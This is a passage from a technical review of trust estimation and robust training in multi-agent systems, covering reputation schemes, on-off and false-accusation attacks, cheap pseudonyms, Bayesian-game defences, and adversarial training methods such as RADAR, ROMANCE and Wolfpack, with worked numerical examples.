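Engineers soon used similar estimates in communication networks. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) simulated radio networks without fixed infrastructure and found that trust estimates improved throughput and helped detect malicious nodes. They also studied attacks on the estimates, which become worthwhile as soon as other agents act on those estimates.

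### Betraying after good behaviour

Suppose an agent performs 20 good acts and then 5 bad ones. Its trust value rises to 21/22, or 0.95, and then falls only to 21/27, or 0.78. After 20 good acts, it takes 21 bad acts in a row to bring the value below 0.5, and after 200 good acts it takes 201. An agent can also act badly every fifth time indefinitely and keep a trust value near 0.8. A team that excludes only agents below 0.75 will probably never exclude this one once its record is long.

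A count also treats all acts as equally important, while an attacker can save its betrayal for the one that matters most. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. One defence is to give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. This makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial deals, but it does not stop an attacker's first large fraud.

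Jøsang and Ismail handle changing behaviour with a *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The observer multiplies both old counts by $\lambda$ before adding each new act. With $\lambda = 1$ it forgets nothing, and with $\lambda = 0$ it counts only the last act. The table shows how this changes the example.

| Forgetting factor | After 20 good acts | After 5 bad acts | After 5 more good acts |
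|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

Forgetting makes trust both fall and recover faster. With a factor of 0.8, five good acts undo most of the damage from five betrayals. Forgetting also limits how much trust an honest agent can earn, because the counts never add up to more than $1/(1-\lambda)$. At 0.8 that limit is five acts, so trust cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.86.

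In *TrustGuard* (2005), Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu tried to make trust easy to lose and slow to regain. Their trust value combines an agent's recent rating $R$, the average $H$ of its past ratings, and the change $R - H$, which gets more weight when behaviour worsens. One experiment used $0.2R + 0.8H + 0.2(R-H)$ for falling ratings and $0.2R + 0.8H + 0.05(R-H)$ for rising ones. With these weights, one period of bad behaviour after a perfect history lowers an agent's trust value from 1 to 0.6, while one perfect period after a long bad spell raises it only from 0 to 0.25.

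They measured the burden on an attacker as the average amount by which its real behaviour exceeded its trust value. Good behaviour that has not yet earned trust adds to the burden, and trust the attacker no longer deserves subtracts from it. In simulations with about 1,024 agents, the attackers alternated between ten good periods and ten bad ones. When the system's memory covered 5, 10 and 15 periods, the burdens were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. Memory longer than the attacker's cycle seems to help a great deal, but the researchers also changed the weights between the shortest and longest memories, so memory length may not explain the whole difference.

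An attacker that knows the length of the memory can time its cycle of good and bad behavior to match, which Srivatsa and colleagues identify as the strategy that takes the least effort. With a memory of ten periods, an agent that had misbehaved for 100 periods could recover its reputation by behaving well for ten. They therefore store older ratings in less detail, averaging them over increasingly long intervals, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. An attacker can still outlast this memory, but it has to behave well for much longer.

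Restoring trust slowly also penalizes honest robots, because one that has recovered from a temporary fault looks like an attacker pausing between attacks. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) designed a scheme to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks before restoring trust, and tested it in a simulated sensor network. If an attacker copies the pattern of a fault exactly, no scheme that relies only on behaviour can distinguish the two.

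### False accusations

An observer that has seen little of a teammate can ask others about it. Jøsang and Ismail combine independent reports by adding their counts of good and bad acts, so liars can change the trust value a lot. Suppose an observer has seen a teammate perform four good acts and no bad ones, which gives a trust value of 5/6, or 0.83. If three witnesses each falsely report ten bad acts, the value falls to 5/36, or 0.14.

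The usual reply is to weight each report by the reputation of the witness. If the observer has counted $r_w$ good and $s_w$ bad acts by the witness, and the witness reports $r$ good and $s$ bad acts by the teammate, Jøsang and Ismail replace the reported bad acts with

$$s' = \frac{2\,r_w\,s}{(s_w+2)(r+s+2)+2\,r_w},$$

and do the same for the good acts. A witness with no record has no influence. One with two good and eight bad acts reduces its ten alleged offences to 0.3. But one with 18 good acts and no bad ones still contributes six, and three such witnesses together would lower the teammate's trust value to 5/24, or 0.21.

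This works if agents that behave well also report honestly. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that an agent may provide good service while lying about its competitors. They therefore compare the witness's ratings with the observer's own for agents that both have dealt with, and give more weight to witnesses whose ratings are similar. If the observer rated three agents 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and a witness rated them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the witness's similarity is about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. In their simulations, this method beat weighting by reputation when many agents were malicious and worked together.

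When an observer judges witnesses by how closely their ratings of shared acquaintances match its own, a witness can rate those acquaintances honestly and lie only about an agent the observer has never met. The lie does not lower the witness's similarity, because the observer has no rating of that agent to compare. The observer would discover the lie only by dealing with the accused agent, which the lie has led it to avoid. *TRAVOS*, by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), also addresses inaccurate reports about agents with which the observer has little or no experience. In robot teams, a robot can sometimes go and check the disputed fact, which online buyers often cannot do.

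### Fresh identities

With the beta estimate, any agent whose trust value falls below 0.5 would gain by leaving and returning under a new name, because newcomers start at 0.5. The trust a team gives to strangers therefore limits how severely it can punish any agent.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this as a repeated game. In each round, players meet at random in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Both receive 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after every round, and the same number of newcomers replace them.

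If names are permanent and at most half of the players leave each round, full cooperation can last. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players who followed the rules in the previous round, and refuses to cooperate with those who broke them. If players can change names for free, a player can defect every round and return as a newcomer in the next, earning 2 each time instead of 1. The players could prevent this by agreeing that everyone stops cooperating after a single defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

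Friedman and Resnick study groups whose members can easily take new names. They prove that, when a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers, including honest ones, must accept poor treatment until they have earned a reputation.

The alternative is to make names expensive or impossible to replace. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers, but it keeps out honest participants who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person a single name for each community without revealing their identity. A fleet operator can similarly limit each robot to one name by issuing it a single cryptographic key. Enforcing such a limit is harder in an open system where anyone can start another software agent at almost no cost.

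### Learning whom to ignore

Reputation scores based on counts of good and bad acts require someone to label each act, but a trained team often has only its shared reward. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets agents learn from reward which neighbours to trust.

The agents stand on a square grid and try to agree on the correct value, 1. Each starts with 1 with a probability between 0.7 and 1, and otherwise with 0. At every step, an honest agent receives its neighbours' values and adopts one at random from these and its own. Unreliable agents ignore all messages and always send 0. An honest agent with four neighbours, one of them unreliable, has a one in five chance of copying that neighbour's false value at each step. Even if its other neighbours always send 1, it will almost certainly copy the false value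 at least once in a 30-step episode and then pass it on.

To prevent this, each honest agent has a switch for every neighbour. All switches start on, and the agent can flip at most one per step. It learns when to flip them by *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. The reward is +1 when the agent and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

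Fung and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 episodes and evaluated them for 2,000, repeating this with 30 random arrangements. The share of honest agents with the correct value was significantly higher than in teams that trusted everyone. The paper plots these success rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. The improvement persisted on grids of up to 100 agents, a quarter of them unreliable, and in a test where unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random. All methods did better in that test because half of those random messages were correct.

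The agents did not learn to judge their neighbours well. Their switches often disagreed with the true state of the network, they trusted one another too little, and trust was often one-sided. This is unsurprising, because an agent's policy depends only on its own switches, so it cannot react to the messages it receives during an episode. The unreliable agents also stay in the same places throughout each training run. At best, an agent learns that, for example, the neighbour to its left is unreliable. If an attacker later took over the neighbour to its right instead, the agent would still ignore the one to its left.

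The reward may also fail to help the agents that most need to learn. An unreliable neighbour of the main kind always holds the wrong value, so if the reward counts that neighbour, an honest agent beside it receives −1 at every step whatever it does, and has nothing to learn from. Success could still rise, because any reduction in trust slows the spread of false values. If every agent ignored its neighbours, 70% to 100% of agents would keep a correct starting value in these tests. Fung and colleagues compared their method with trusting everyone and with perfect knowledge of who is reliable. Comparing it with trusting no one would show how much the agents had learned.

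### Trust from noisy observations

Another approach starts with a direct but unreliable signal of each neighbour's honesty. In a radio network, for example, the physical properties of a transmission may give some indication of whether the sender is genuine. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, Akgün, Gil and colleagues (2022) show how a team can use such signals when communication runs in only one direction, so an agent may have to send information to a neighbour it cannot hear from.

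Each time agent $j$ sends a message to agent $i$, agent $i$ obtains a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. It adds up how far these observations lie above or below one half,

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

and trusts $j$ as long as the total is not negative. Observations of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 give a total of 0.4, so $i$ trusts $j$ despite one poor signal.

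For agents it cannot hear, $i$ averages the opinions of the neighbours it currently trusts. Suppose it trusts two neighbours, an honest agent whose opinion of a distant traitor is 0 and a second traitor whose opinion of the first is 1. The average is 0.5, which counts as trust under the rule. Once $i$ identifies the second traitor from its own observations, it drops that traitor's opinion and the average becomes 0.

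Akgün and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every honest agent eventually classifies all the others correctly with probability 1. The observations must average more than 1/2 for honest senders and less than 1/2 for malicious ones. These averages must stay constant, and successive observations of the same agent must be independent. Honest agents must also be able to pass information to one another through honest agents alone, and each malicious agent must be directly observed by at least one honest agent.

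The individual observations can be unreliable. If a signal is right 60% of the time, an agent that adds up 11 signals still misjudges its neighbour about 25% of the time, but with 101 signals the error rate falls to about 2%. The theorem guarantees that the mistakes will end at some finite time, but it puts no limit on how long that takes, and it may be too late for the team.

An attacker that changes its behaviour violates the requirement of a constant average. If its observations average 0.7 for 100 steps, its total reaches 20, and if they then drop to 0.3, the agent keeps trusting it for about another 100 steps. The reputation count has the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* extends the theory to attacks whose rate varies over time and to observations that are not independent, and proves that honest agents still eventually classify their neighbours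 correctly.

The trust observation must be a signal that the attacker cannot control, and a physical property of the attacker's transmissions is more promising than its choice of actions. Trained teams already have a normality score, but it is unsuitable because the scores are not independent and an adaptive attacker could keep its average score high enough for the total to grow in its favour.

### Planning with a belief

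An agent can plan directly with a posterior belief by using it to calculate the expected reward of each choice, whereas a trust value doesn't specify how the agent should act on it.

Suppose an agent can work with a partner, which yields a reward of 10 if the partner is honest and 0 if it is a traitor, or work alone, which always yields 4. If $b$ is the probability that the partner is a traitor, working together yields $10(1-b)$ on average, which exceeds 4 as long as $b$ is below 0.6. An agent that thinks its partner is 55% likely to be a traitor should still cooperate, because compared with working alone it gains 6 if the partner is honest and loses only 4 if it isn't. If working alone yielded 8, the agent should cooperate only when $b$ is below 0.2.

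If a quarter of partners are traitors, an agent that plans only on this *prior*, the probability before it has observed anything, always works with its partner and earns 7.5 on average. An agent that knew which partners were traitors would earn 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. Evidence can make up part of the difference. If honest partners arrive late 10% of the time and traitors 70% of the time, the agent's belief that its partner is a traitor rises to 0.7 when the partner is late and falls to 0.1 when it is on time. The agent should work alone when its partner is late and work with it otherwise, which earns 7.75 on average.

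*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* applies this reasoning to trained teams. A Bayesian game is one in which players have hidden types, here honest or compromised, and form beliefs about them. Let $\theta$ be the list of types, $H$ an agent's history, and $V_\theta$ the team's expected return given those types. The two ways of planning are then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right].$$

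Here $\pi$ is the honest agents' policy and $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's. In both cases the attacker does as much harm as it can. The policy on the left maximises the return averaged over the prior, which game theorists call *ex ante* planning. The policy on the right is called *ex interim* and uses the posterior belief, which each agent updates as it watches the others. The researchers argue that most earlier robust training was *ex ante* and often produced overcautious teams, because it treated every teammate as a possible enemy and gave the policy no explicit estimate of which one was.

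The two kinds of policy differ less than they appear to, since both can use the agent's history. The agent in the example could decide in advance to work alone whenever its partner is late, and earn the same 7.75 without calculating a belief. For a single decision maker with a correct prior, the best advance plan based on the history is always as good as replanning after each observation. An explicit belief may help mainly because a neural network then doesn't have to learn the inference.

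Computing an exact belief would also require knowing every agent's policy, which agents do not know after deployment. The researchers therefore train a network to estimate each teammate's type from an agent's history, using the true types available during training. They train the attacker at the same time and update it faster than the team, so that the team always trains against a nearly worst-case attacker. They prove that this procedure converges under certain restrictive assumptions, but proving convergence without them remains an open problem.

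### Testing belief-based teams

The researchers tested the method in a simple matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging with four agents and three food items, and on a StarCraft map where four marines fight three. If an attacker controls one of the four marines, the other three still have an even fight, whereas losing one unit on 2s3z leaves the team outnumbered. The marine map therefore mostly tests whether a traitor can mislead its teammates.

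After training, the researchers froze the team's policy and trained new attackers against it to take over each agent in turn, using five random seeds. These attackers received no explicit reward for looking honest, but could still learn to do so if it lowered the team's reward, because the team's actions depended on its belief. Further tests used random actions, three levels of false observations, and attackers trained against other teams.

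Averaged over all the attacks, the belief-based team earned 5.81% more reward than the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88% more in Foraging and 25.45% more in StarCraft. Against attackers trained specifically to defeat it, its reward was close to the maximum possible under attack in all three tasks. Without an attack, it did about as well as an ordinary team. It also withstood false observations that it had not encountered in training, presumably because such observations cause harm by changing the victim's actions.

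Two of the comparisons are more informative than the averages. The first is with a team trained the same way but without a belief network. In StarCraft, this team split its fire between two enemies instead of concentrating on one. When the traitor advanced, two damaged marines retreated as if help were coming, which left a weaker marine exposed, and the enemy killed it. The marines with the belief network concentrated their fire, and healthy ones moved forward to shield the weak.

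The other comparison is with a team that was told each agent's true type. The belief-based team was about as robust, so better identification would probably have added little in these tests. The beliefs may have been accurate, or the tasks may have required only a rough idea of who the traitor was, as in the two-action example, where any belief above 0.6 leads to the same choice as certainty.

### When belief reaches the truth

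The Bayesian-game paper also claims that, as time goes to infinity, the policy based on the posterior does at least as well as the one based on the prior, because the belief converges to the true type. The proof assumes a finite number of types, each with a nonzero prior probability. Convergence also requires that the types behave differently from one another, that they stay fixed, and that the observer's model of them is right.

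With the teammate from the first example, the belief does converge. When the teammate is compromised, each step raises the log odds by 0.167 on average, which is the KL divergence between the two kinds of behaviour. Starting from 0.1, the belief takes about 16 steps on average to reach 0.6. This later convergence is of little use to a team whose battle is decided in the first ten steps.

If a traitor behaves exactly like an honest agent until the decisive moment, the divergence is zero and the belief stays at the prior. In the example with late partners, a traitor can be late as rarely as an honest partner. Lateness then carries no information, and the agent's average reward falls from 7.75 back to 7.5. A worst-case attacker has a strong incentive to do this, so the argument from convergence fails against such an attacker. The conclusion can still hold, because an agent whose correct belief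 never moves makes the same choices as it would using the prior, and therefore does no worse.

A wrong model is more dangerous because further evidence can make the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the observer expects traitors to retreat often, but the actual traitor always attacks, choosing useless targets that the observer cannot see. Each attack multiplies the odds of treachery by 0.4/0.6, so after ten steps the observer's belief that the teammate is a traitor has fallen from 10% to about 0.2%. The belief network faces this risk whenever an attacker differs from those in its training. Similarly, exact Bayesian agents that assume at most one traitor will never conclude that there are two.

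The problem of stored credit returns when a teammate's type can change. If the teammate behaves honestly for 100 steps, the odds that it is compromised fall to about one in five million. If an attacker then takes it over, the observer's belief that it is compromised takes about 95 steps on average to reach 0.6. The observer can reduce this delay by assuming that an honest agent has, say, a 1% chance of becoming compromised at each step. The belief then never falls much below 1%, and the delay shrinks to about 30 steps or less. However, the observer never becomes fully confident in an honest teammate, and a short run of unusual actions is enough to raise suspicion.

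The experiments in the Bayesian-game paper fixed each agent's type for the whole episode and allowed only one attacker. The paper describes several attackers, intermittent attacks and more than two types as straightforward extensions. The model can represent all three, but intermittent attacks remove the fixed type on which the convergence argument depends.

Honest agents can also fail to coordinate when they hold different beliefs about a teammate. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if two honest agents both join a third. If one believes with 55% probability that the third is a traitor and the other believes it with 65%, the first joins and the second works alone, so the first earns nothing even if the third is honest. Fung and colleagues observed a related difficulty when their agents failed to establish mutual trust, and suggested letting agents recommend trust values to one another. This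 would help them coordinate but also give a traitor another opportunity to make false accusations.

Work from 2026 addresses parts of these problems. *Learning Node Trustworthiness in Permissioned Blockchain Consensus Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces fixed reputation rules with learned ones, because fixed rules adapt poorly when the computers that validate transactions change their behaviour. Kazari and Dán's training against attackers of varying severity is the closest successor to the Bayesian game. It makes a new attacker less likely to fall outside the team's model, though attackers trained to look normal remained a problem.

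## Robust value decomposition: withstanding a traitor without naming it

A team can also limit the damage without estimating who is compromised. Engineers train it with misbehaving teammates so that its policies lose as little performance as possible, whichever agent misbehaves. These methods usually don't identify the compromised agent. An attacker therefore has no detector to evade and gains nothing merely by looking normal.

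### Why ordinary values mislead

Value decomposition lets each agent pick its own best action on the understanding that the others do the same. That understanding enters during training. QMIX and similar algorithms move their estimate for the team's current actions towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{total}}(\tau', a').$$

The maximum is taken over every agent's next action, so the target is computed as if all agents will cooperate from the next step on. Suppose opening a gate gives a reward of 0 now and 10 at the next step if a partner drives through, while guarding the gate gives 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for opening is 9.9. It stays at 9.9 even if the partner often stalls during training, because it uses the partner's best action rather than the one it took. If the partner is a traitor and stalls, the agent still opens the gate and receives 0 instead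 of 4.

Robust methods let an attacker control the partner during training and treat the partner's behaviour as part of the environment. If the partner drives through only 30% of the time, opening is worth 2.97, so the agent learns to guard. The methods differ mainly in how many teammates misbehave during training, for how long and how cleverly.

### From universal suspicion to a fixed share of traitors

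M3DDPG, an algorithm from 2019, makes each agent treat all its teammates as hostile. Agent $i$ looks for the policy that does best against the worst combination of everyone else's actions:

$$\max_{\pi^i} \min_{a^{-i}} Q_i(s, a^i, a^{-i}).$$

Finding the exact worst combination of teammates' actions takes too much computation, so the algorithm treats the value function as locally linear and shifts those actions a small step in the most harmful direction.

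This works poorly for cooperative tasks. If two robots must lift a crate together and each assumes the other is an enemy, lifting and idling both have a value of 0, so neither robot can learn which is better. The small steps cause another problem, because Li and colleagues note that M3DDPG's agents withstand slight disturbances of the whole team but fail when one agent is disturbed strongly, which is closer to what a traitor does.

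*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) makes a less extreme assumption about hostile teammates. Its training scheme, ARTS, fixes the share of hostile agents in advance. Preparing each agent separately for every possible set of hostile teammates would take too many opponents. In a team of eight with four hostile agents, each honest agent could face 35 different sets. ARTS instead trains an honest and a hostile policy for each agent and randomly chooses which agents use which in each episode. Honest agents receive the team's reward, and hostile agents receive its negative. Only the hostile agents can tell who is on which side.

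The test was a simulated factory on a five-by-five grid. Each agent had four tasks to finish at particular machines and then had to reach the exit, all within 50 steps. Agents could share a position only at certain hubs, so a hostile agent could do damage by standing in the way. When three quarters of the agents were hostile, at most half of the honest agents from ordinarily trained teams finished. In the eight-agent factory, agents that had trained with three quarters hostile did better, and more than 60% of them finished in every test with at least half the agents hostile. (These agents learned independently, without value decomposition.)

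The same training made agents finish less often when their partners were honest. Hostile agents tried to block the others' paths, so honest ones learned to keep away from everyone. Phan and colleagues attribute this caution to the agents' inability to tell honest teammates from hostile ones. The agents' networks also had no memory of earlier steps, so an agent could not learn during an episode that a particular teammate kept blocking it.

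### How RADAR trains a team

An engineer using ARTS has to choose the share of traitors before knowing how many there will be. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that choice. Its method, RADAR, keeps an honest and a hostile policy for each agent but varies the number of traitors during training.

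RADAR trains in phases of ten episodes. At the start of each phase, it samples the hostile share $R$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For each episode, it picks $\lceil RN \rceil$ of the $N$ agents at random to be hostile, and the rest are honest. With four agents and $R = 0.3$, two are hostile. After the ten episodes, RADAR updates only the honest policies or only the hostile ones, alternating from phase to phase, so that each side trains against opponents whose policies stay fixed.

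Read literally, this rounding rule puts at least one traitor in every training team. With four agents, teams have one, two, three or four traitors equally often, so the honest policies never train as a complete team, and a quarter of the phases contain no honest agents.

To give individual agents credit for a shared result, RADAR learns a separate additive value function for each side. If $D_{\text{pro}}$ and $D_{\text{ant}}$ are the honest and hostile agents in an episode and $G$ is the honest team's return, the two sums are trained to satisfy

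$$\sum_{i \in D_{\text{pro}}} Q_i^{\text{pro}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G\right], \qquad \sum_{j \in D_{\text{ant}}} Q_j^{\text{ant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G\right].$$

The agents would learn nothing from a single sum of values over both teams. The honest team earns $G$ and the hostile team earns $-G$, so the combined return is 0 whatever the agents do. The networks could predict that return perfectly by assigning 0 to every agent's actions, which would give the agents no reason to prefer one action over another.

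Plain addition also works when the number of terms changes between episodes, for example from two to seven, whereas QMIX's mixing network has a fixed number of inputs, one per agent.

Phan and colleagues include the factor $|D_{\text{pro}}|/N$ to adjust for team size, because large honest teams earn larger returns, which could give them too much weight in training. But the formula as published doesn't even out the returns. With $N = 4$, if four honest agents earn 12 and a lone honest agent earns 3, the targets become 12 and 0.75, which are further apart than the returns were. The factor does keep a lone agent from taking the credit for a whole team, because if the honest agents share credit equally, each one's value is $G/N$, however many of them there are.

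### Testing RADAR

Phan and colleagues used two environments. In the first, four predators on a seven-by-seven grid, or eight on a ten-by-ten grid, chased prey that moved at random. A predator could catch prey only by reaching its cell while another predator was within sight. The second was the factory again, with four or sixteen agents. The score covered only the honest agents, using captures per agent in the first environment and the share that finished all their tasks in the second.

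Most earlier studies had trained a new attacker against each finished team. Phan and colleagues instead prepared 40 groups of test agents, so that every method faced the same ones. Ten groups were cooperative strangers, which replaced half the team. The other 30 were traitors, with ten groups each replacing a quarter, half and three quarters of the team. A team's *worst-case performance* was its lowest score across the 40 groups. Phan and colleagues trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes per run.

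RADAR clearly had the best worst-case score in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the small predator task, ordinary methods such as QMIX did about as well. M3DDPG came last in all four, which Phan and colleagues attribute to a lack of useful training signal when every teammate is an enemy. They plotted the worst-case scores as curves without listing the values, so the size of RADAR's advantage is less clear than the ranking.

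The difference was clearer in larger teams. Ordinary methods had an especially poor worst case in the factory with 16 agents, even though it has more honest workers to make up for a traitor than the factory with four. RADAR's worst case was better in the larger version of each task.

Versions of RADAR that fix the share of hostile agents show why a random share helps. In the four-agent factory, training without traitors gave better average results than training with half the team hostile, but with 16 agents it gave worse ones. RADAR came first or second in both settings without tuning. The version with a single honest agent improved fastest at first, then declined because the hostile agents learned to stall it.

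The "worst case" in these tests is only the worst of 40 prepared groups. Phan and colleagues trained those groups with fixed-share versions of RADAR itself, which may favour a team that met similar traitors in training. A new attacker trained against the finished team could do more damage.

Training also can't prevent some kinds of damage. In the four-agent factory, a traitor can stand on the entry path and block every agent behind it. The honest agents then can't finish their tasks, however well they have learned, unless someone removes the traitor.

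### Attackers that strike briefly

RADAR's traitors are hostile at every step. More recent training methods give the attacker a limited number of interventions, which it can spread over different agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) lets the attacker overwrite at most $K$ actions per battle. The attacker chooses which agent to hijack and when, and the hijacked agent then takes the action that its own value function rates lowest.

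A team trained against one such attacker may learn only how to beat that attacker. Their 2023 method, ROMANCE, therefore evolves a collection of attackers. It picks the most harmful ones from an archive, trains them further against the team, and rewards them for choosing victims differently from one another. A new attacker enters the archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of its nearest neighbour. Otherwise, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random. A penalty discourages attackers from using up their interventions at the start of the battle.

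On the StarCraft map 2s3z, ordinary QMIX won 26.7% of its battles against unseen evolved attackers with eight interventions per battle. Training against a single attacker raised this to 56.1%, a simpler population of attackers to 64.1%, and ROMANCE to 81.6%. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 97.9% and ordinary QMIX 92.8%.

These attackers still hijack one agent at a time without following up. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attacker that also targets the agents that come to help. It hijacks a random agent for one step and calculates how the loss would change the other agents' value functions. The agents whose value functions would change most are the likely helpers, so the attacker hijacks them for the next three steps. A network that predicts the course of the battle helps it choose moments when the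 attack will harm the team most.

Lee and colleagues then trained a team against this attack and compared it with teams trained with other methods. The table gives average percentage win rates over six StarCraft maps.

| Training | No attack | Random hijacking | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random hijacking | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
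| One learned attacker | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack training | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The Wolfpack-trained team did best in every column, including against the evolved attackers that ROMANCE trains teams to resist. In recorded battles, its free units moved back to protect the hijacked ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to training that stops the team from relying on particular members for help.

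Results from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same map. Ordinary QMIX won 54.0% of its 2s3z battles against evolved attackers in the Wolfpack tests, twice its win rate in Yuan and colleagues' own tests.

### A changed environment

A drone team may also fail because the wind differs from the simulator's, with every member still honest. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, train teams for this kind of uncertainty. They define a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments around the one used for training and estimate what each joint action is worth in the worst of them:

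$$Q_{\text{total}}^{\mathcal{P}}(h,a) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} Q_{\text{total}}^{P}(h,a).$$

Here $h$ is the joint history of all the agents. If the real environment lies within the set, the team's true value is at least this high.

If each agent prepares for its own worst case, the agents may prepare for different environments. Suppose two controllers heat two rooms. The first controller's bold setting is worth 5 in cold weather and 0 in warm weather, while its cautious setting is always worth 3. The second room is worth 0 in cold weather and 10 in warm weather, whatever the controllers do. The first controller's own worst case is warm weather, so it would choose the cautious setting. But the building's worst case is cold weather, when the bold setting gives a total of 5 and the cautious setting gives 3. Qu and colleagues therefore measure every agent's values in the single environment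 that is worst for the team. They prove that each agent's best action is then part of the team's best joint action, whether the agents' values are combined by a plain sum or by QMIX.

One version of the method allows the environment to replace the normal next state with an arbitrary one with probability $\rho$. If the worst possible future is worth 0, the training target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\max_{a'} Q_{\text{total}}^{\mathcal{P}}(h',a').$$

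The only change from the ordinary target is a smaller discount factor, which makes the team rely less on the future.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on heating and cooling in simulated buildings. When both climate and season differed from those in training, the version that limits the total variation distance between environments raised the normalised return from 0.440 to 0.627 for plain sums and from 0.478 to 0.520 for QMIX, though the QMIX gain is within the margin of error. In StarCraft, they added noise to the enemy positions that each unit observed. A small $\rho$ improved the win rate, but a large one made the team too cautious, and it did worse.

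They did not test hostile teammates. In principle the theory could cover one, because an attacker that overwrites a quarter of an agent's actions changes the next state with a probability of at most 0.25. But setting $\rho$ to 0.25 would cut a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.74, and the team would look only about four steps ahead. If the attacker controlled the agent all the time, $\rho$ would have to be 1, and the team would ignore future rewards altogether.

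The next table sets out which uncertainty each method covers.

| Method | Uncertainty covered | What the team meets in training |
|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | Hostile teammates | Slightly harmful changes to every teammate's action |
| ARTS | Hostile teammates | A fixed share of traitors for the whole episode |
| RADAR | Hostile teammates | A random share of traitors for the whole episode |
| ROMANCE | Briefly hijacked teammates | A limited number of forced actions |
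| Wolfpack training | Briefly hijacked teammates | Short attacks on one agent and then on its helpers |
| Robust value factorisation | Changed environment, with a test on noisy observations | No attacker, only pessimistic estimates of the future |

### Training choices that matter

Part of a team's robustness comes from settings unrelated to attackers. In their large study, Li and colleagues also varied such settings one at a time, and in 9 of the 18 tasks the settings had more influence than the choice of learning algorithm.

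Three choices helped consistently. The first was letting the critic, the network that estimates values, learn faster than the actor, the network that chooses actions. The second was using Leaky ReLU, an activation function that keeps network units from becoming inactive. Inactive units can switch on unexpectedly when a disturbance produces unfamiliar inputs. The third was saving the version of the team that scored best during training instead of the last one, since robustness kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off.

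Some standard techniques were harmful on average. Two of them, GAE and PopArt, are meant to steady learning. GAE smooths estimates of an action's advantage, and PopArt rescales rewards. Sharing one network among all agents also hurt, especially where agents had different jobs, as they did at different junctions of a road network. Li and colleagues still recommend sharing for teams of identical agents.

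MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. The best algorithm to start from therefore depends on whether the main concern is a hijacked teammate or faulty sensors.

With the best settings for each task, robustness rose by 35% on average and performance without disturbances by 53%. These figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. The chosen settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, a robust training method they had not used to choose them, by 66%, which is better evidence that the settings help. The study tested only policy-gradient algorithms, so the results may not apply to QMIX or other value decomposition methods.

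### The price of caution

Every robust method risks making the team perform worse when all its members are honest. In the example with a partner who may be a traitor, an agent that always works alone earns 4 even when cooperation would have earned 10.

This loss varies widely. In the RADAR tests, the ordinary methods worked slightly better than RADAR with cooperative strangers in three settings, but worse in the 16-agent factory. In the Wolfpack tests, the team trained against one learned attacker won 92.5% of its battles when there was no attack, compared with 98.7% for ordinary QMIX. Much of that gap came from a few maps where training sometimes went badly wrong. On one, the average win rate was 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points between runs.

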